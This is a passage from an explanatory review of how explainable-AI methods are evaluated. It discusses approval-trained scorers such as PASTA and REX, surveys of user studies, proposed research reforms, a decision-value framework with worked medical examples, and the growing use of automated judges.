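where λ sets how much human approval counts. Suppose a network recognises cars mainly by the road, and both numbers run from 0 to 1. With only the road visible, the model's score is 0.9 but the predicted rating is 0.2. With only the car visible, the model's score is 0.5 and the predicted rating is 0.8.

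| λ | Weight with the road visible | Weight with the car visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

As λ rises, the highlighted area of the heat map moves from the road to the car, which makes the map more convincing, but the network still relies on the road. In the researchers' examples, a modest use of PASTA appeared to make the heat maps slightly more precise. With λ at 1, the heat maps began to highlight areas that had no basis in the model and left out others. The researchers warn that optimising an explanation in this way would neglect the model's true behaviour.

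Using PASTA to choose between existing explanations is safer. When the researchers picked the heat map with the highest PASTA score for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods. Every candidate came from a method that analyses the model, so choosing this way could not produce a new explanation designed to appeal to people. But it could still favour a convincing heat map over a more faithful one for a given image.

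### Withholding explanations that score badly

A trained scorer can also determine when a system should not answer. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called REX that scores the explanation of each prediction. If the score is below a threshold, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction and leaves the decision to a person. Existing systems of this kind usually withhold predictions the model is unsure about, but a model can be confident and correct for a bad reason.

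REX is designed not to rely on approval alone. It receives the feature attributions along with estimates of their faithfulness and stability (whether repeated explanations of the same prediction agree). In tests on five datasets, an explanation counted as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible. The researchers simulated plausibility judgements by comparing the attributions with lists of features that should or should not matter, drawn partly from medical guidelines.

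The researchers measured success with the AUROC, the chance that REX gives a randomly chosen good explanation a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, where guessing would give 0.5. REX did better than all the alternatives, but it had the advantage of receiving the same faithfulness and stability estimates that the researchers used to label explanations. They had labelled the least faithful and least stable tenth as bad.

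A separate test used real ratings of 1,050 explanations from a model that estimates the chance that a football shot scores. Participants saw the players' positions, the model's estimate and arrows showing how each feature had affected it, and rated how far they agreed with the explanation. After the researchers removed careless participants and explanations on which people disagreed too much, REX reached an AUROC of 0.64, significantly better than the 0.53 reached by a version of PASTA adapted for tables. However, 0.64 is still far from reliable, and removing the disputed explanations probably made the task easier.

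People who disagree with an explanation of a shot may have found a mistake in either the explanation or the model. If the model wrongly treats a distant goalkeeper as a disadvantage to the shooter, a faithful explanation will show this and football fans will reject it. A program trained on their ratings cannot distinguish this explanation from one that misdescribes a sensible model. Estimates of faithfulness help separate the two cases, but when a good explanation must also be plausible, REX should withhold both explanations.

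Withholding both may be sensible for someone who needs to make a decision, since neither prediction deserves much trust. But the same filter could hinder an engineer looking for faults. If the bank's model used an irrelevant detail to refuse some applicants, the faithful explanations of those refusals would look wrong to loan officers, and a program trained on the officers' ratings would tend to hide those explanations from the engineer, who would need to see them. Neither Stradiotti and colleagues nor Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether people understood a model better, or made better decisions, with the explanations that their programs preferred.

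## How often explanations are tested on people, and the proposed reforms

Researchers would depend less on metrics and trained scorers if they routinely tested explanations on people. Two groups have reviewed the field to find out how often researchers run such tests and how good the tests are.

### A search through 18,254 papers

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They searched for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". Excluding reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English left 18,254 papers.

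A second search kept only papers whose title or abstract also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253 papers. Three people scored each one on whether its explanations had been tested on people. They set aside 16 papers as off topic, such as philosophical arguments about explainability. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 (54%) included a human test. Those 128 are 0.7% of the original 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she works, that she had expected 30% or 40%.

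Some of the 109 papers without a test described an experiment as unnecessary because their model was explainable by design. The apartment experiments give good reason to doubt this, since seeing a simple model's weights made people worse at correcting one of its large mistakes. In other papers, researchers trained their system on data from people or compared its output with human labels, but did not show anyone the explanations.

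### What the keyword search could miss

The 0.7% figure is best read as a minimum, because the calculation treats the 18,001 papers that Suh and colleagues did not read as having no human test. The second search did not include the words "study" or "participant", so it would miss an abstract that mentions "a user study with 200 participants" unless the abstract also contained one of the listed phrases. It would also miss a paper that describes its experiment only in the main text.

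Other counts suggest that the search missed many studies. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists 220 papers with XAI user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. The yearly number rose from 6 in 2018 to 84 in 2021. Suh and colleagues themselves cite a survey that found user evaluations in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences.

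They argue that even if their search had missed nine out of ten human tests, the share would rise only to 7%. This is a fair point about how rare the tests are, but they could have estimated directly how many the search missed. For example, if they had read a random sample of 200 excluded papers and found human tests in 20, the true share would be around 10%.

Some of the 18,254 papers may not need a human test. Suh and colleagues give the example of scientists who use explanations to make a discovery in their own field, which other experts can check directly. They believe such papers are a small minority but did not count them. Their finding that nearly half of the 237 papers had no human test is therefore more informative than the 0.7%, because they read all 237.

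### Problems with the tests that researchers do run

The 128 papers with a human test varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some tested only two or three experts. In many, researchers asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical or logical errors.

Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, examined this second problem in 607 papers with user studies. They report that most of the studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations like those in the pension experiment. In most studies, the participants and settings also bore little resemblance to those for which the explanations were meant.

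Without a baseline and a placebo, researchers cannot isolate what the explanations contributed. If other researchers cannot reproduce a study, they cannot check whether its result was due to chance. A result from online workers may not apply to doctors or loan officers. *Towards Better User Requirements* (2022) criticizes the many XAI studies that recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, for this reason.

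Suh and colleagues counted missing tests, and Pičulin and colleagues looked for faults in existing ones, so fixing one problem would not fix the other. If each of the 109 untested papers had included a survey of ten colleagues about whether its explanations were clear, all 237 papers would count as validated, but the field would have 109 more studies with no baseline, no placebo and unrealistic users.

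Pičulin and colleagues therefore call for higher standards in user studies and less reliance on functional metrics. They also want the AI community to value good user studies more. A careful experiment takes longer than calculating a deletion score, and researchers have less reason to run one if reviewers give them little credit for it.

### Foundations before new methods

Better experiments will not help much until researchers decide what an explanation is for. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, argue that the field should have agreed on goals and ways to measure success before developing methods. They want researchers to put less effort into new methods and more into defining explanations, specifying the properties they need, evaluating them and connecting them to real uses.

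Their evidence includes a survey of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. According to the results, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% formally defined their goal and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the percentages are approximate.

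The 11% would be about 68 papers from three conferences in two years, more than half as many as Suh and colleagues found in the whole database. Some of the other 89% may not have needed a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on model internals if its main goal is scientific understanding of how these systems work, and 19% of the papers in their survey were about mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations.

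Whether the exemption applies depends on what the researchers claim, so the same method can be exempt in one paper and not in another. Suppose they claim that one unit of a network detects curves and that switching it off changes how the network classifies circles. They can test this with experiments on the network. If they also claim that a picture of the unit helps engineers find mistakes, they need to test that on engineers.

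Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only four had run a user study. Even so, 26 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer the survey. The answers also measure perceived usefulness, which can mislead in the same way as perceived understanding.

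One objection is that deep learning developed without a settled theory, so useful explanation methods might also come before theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their models' predictions becoming more accurate, while XAI has no equivalent sign of progress. Prediction tests could provide one, but only if researchers agreed on which tests to use and ran them more often.

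The paper ends with a checklist for researchers:

- Define precisely what the explanation should achieve.
- Make claims that an experiment could disprove.
- Test whether the explanation is faithful to the model.
- Describe a specific real use.
- Test the explanation in that setting with its intended users.

In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026), Srinivas adds that a paper can be good without meeting every item, and that he and his colleagues do not always meet them all. He makes an exception for the second item, because he thinks researchers should consider removing claims that are hard to disprove.

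### Measuring an explanation by the decisions it improves

The claim that an explanation "helps doctors" is too vague to disprove, because it doesn't specify which decision should improve or by how much. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman instead define an explanation's value as the improvement it allows in a stated decision. Researchers first have to list the possible actions, the unknown facts that matter to the decision, and a score for each combination of action and fact.

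In one example, a doctor decides whether a patient needs a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Leaving the patient untested scores 0.5 in this version.

In this invented example, 40 of 100 patients have a disease. Fifty patients have a faint mark on their scans, and 35 of them are ill. Of the 50 without the mark, only 5 are ill. A model predicts the disease from the scan, and its explanation highlights the mark. The table assumes that, within each group of 50, doctors are no more likely to biopsy ill patients than healthy ones.

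| Who decides | Biopsies, patients with the mark | Biopsies, patients without it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker who knows only that 40% are ill | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Doctors with the scan and prediction | 30 | 10 | 0.52 |
| Doctors who also have the explanation | 40 | 10 | 0.54 |
| Ideal decision-maker with the scan | 50 | 0 | 0.60 |

The doctors without explanations find 21 ill people in 30 biopsies of patients with the mark, and one in the other 10 biopsies. The 60 untested patients add 30 points, so the average is (21 + 1 + 30) / 100 = 0.52.

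Guo and colleagues calculate three values:

- The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using the information about each patient, here 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.
- The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that doctors' decisions do not already capture, here 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08.
- The behavioural value is the improvement when doctors receive the explanation, here 0.54 − 0.52 = 0.02.

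An increase of 0.02 is a quarter of the 0.08 that was possible, so it is larger than it looks by itself. A clearer explanation or better training might still achieve some of the remaining 0.06.

Researchers can calculate the first two values before anyone sees an explanation, which could prevent pointless experiments. If only 10% of patients with the mark were ill, the best decision would be to leave everyone untested, with or without the scan. The theoretic value would then be zero, and a study that found no benefit would not be evidence about the explanation's quality. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark*, Jessica Hullman recommends checking both values first, then running the experiment and comparing its result with them.

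Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from this kind of explanation. The software calculates the explanation from the scan and the model's prediction, which already contain all the information in it. Explanations can help real doctors because people overlook things, and researchers who expect a benefit should be able to say what those things are.

The method depends heavily on the scores. In this example, an untested patient scores 0.5 whether ill or healthy, so missing a serious disease scores the same as correctly avoiding a biopsy. Hospitals would probably score these outcomes differently, which might change the best decisions. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of possible scores when the right one is uncertain. The upper limit of 0.60 also assumes that the data include everything relevant. A doctor who talks to the patient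 might learn something that the scan does not show and exceed that limit.

Some reasons for giving explanations have little to do with improving the recipient's decisions. A reader of Hullman's post argued that people may be owed an explanation out of respect, even if it makes their decisions worse by the chosen score. For example, a loan officer might learn that the AI rejected a trans applicant after counting their lower job security against them, and then approve the loan. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the stated decision problem leaves out something people value.

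### Why practitioners choose automated judges

These reforms all require more human testing or more preparation for it, but many practitioners are moving away from human testing. For *ExCritique* (2026), Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate explanations and similar text written by AI systems. All nine said that automated metrics and automated judges, often AI models that rate another model's output, were becoming popular.

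The five who worked at large technology companies said they almost always used automated judges by default. They needed results quickly, and collecting human ratings was often impractical except in long-term research. The academics were more willing to use human raters. One professor described having people rate a small part of the data and comparing their ratings with the automated scores.

The participants were not especially confident in the judges. One said the most important problem was making sense of the score, and another trusted a score if it matched their own judgement. But checking by hand is slow. In a later experiment, Hossain and colleagues gave 16 people ten minutes to look for faulty explanations or scores. Participants using the researchers' interactive tool examined 6.25 examples on average. At that rate, one person would need about 27 hours to check 1,000 explanations.

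The experiment also produced examples of misleading scores. In one, a model described the relationship between a cow and a sheep in a photograph as symbiotic, when the right answer was that they were competing. One metric gave the explanation full marks because it mentioned both animals. Participants found more potential problems when using the interactive tool than when using a spreadsheet-style display (2.44 compared with 1.69), but nobody independently checked whether the problems were real.

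Automated judges are fast, which makes them useful for finding explanations that need a closer look, but speed doesn't make them a substitute for tests of human understanding. The same is true of simulated users, which can succeed while ignoring the explanations. A researcher in disability studies told Suh and colleagues about a similar shortcut, in which developers sometimes test products for blind people on sighted people wearing blindfolds.

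### Cost, sample size and results that do not transfer

Defenders of functional metrics can point to the difficulty of human studies. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a series of studies in which popular explanation methods did not help people perform better in real uses. The researchers concluded that rigorous testing in real settings was important but hard and time-consuming.

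Small studies are cheaper but often cannot detect a useful gain. For two groups of equal size, a common rule of thumb is

people per group ≈ 16 × (spread of scores / gain to detect)²

where the spread is the standard deviation of people's scores. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 × 3² = 144 people per group. With ten people per group, the gain would have to be about 19 points.

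Better controls make studies more expensive. A study with two explanation methods, a placebo and a group without explanations would need 576 people. Paying online workers £6 each would cost about £3,500, while paying loan officers £50 each would cost nearly £29,000, if enough could be found. Researchers with a fixed budget may have to choose between a large sample and realistic users.

Even a large study may provide little evidence about other settings. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps and found that benefits were less common in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI. Findings on other kinds of explanations also conflict. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag combined studies with 4,589 participants because some researchers had reported better decisions with explanations, while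 others had found no effect or a negative one.

Suh and colleagues answer the objection about cost and unrepresentative samples by noting that researchers already test AI models on datasets that are also biased and slow to collect. They compare releasing an untested explanation method to selling a drug without clinical trials. The comparison also supports some use of functional metrics, because drug companies screen many compounds in the laboratory before testing a few on people.

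Metrics have the problem of transfer too. In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, the metrics that correlated with people's ratings of counterfactual explanations depended on whether the explanations concerned mushrooms, obesity or heart disease. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore propose testing each metric against human performance on a task before using it for that task. For example, a bank could run one careful study of whether loan officers catch more mistakes when explanations score higher on a deletion test. If they do, the bank could use the test to compare later versions of the explanations, and repeat the study when the model, the officers or the kind of loan changes.
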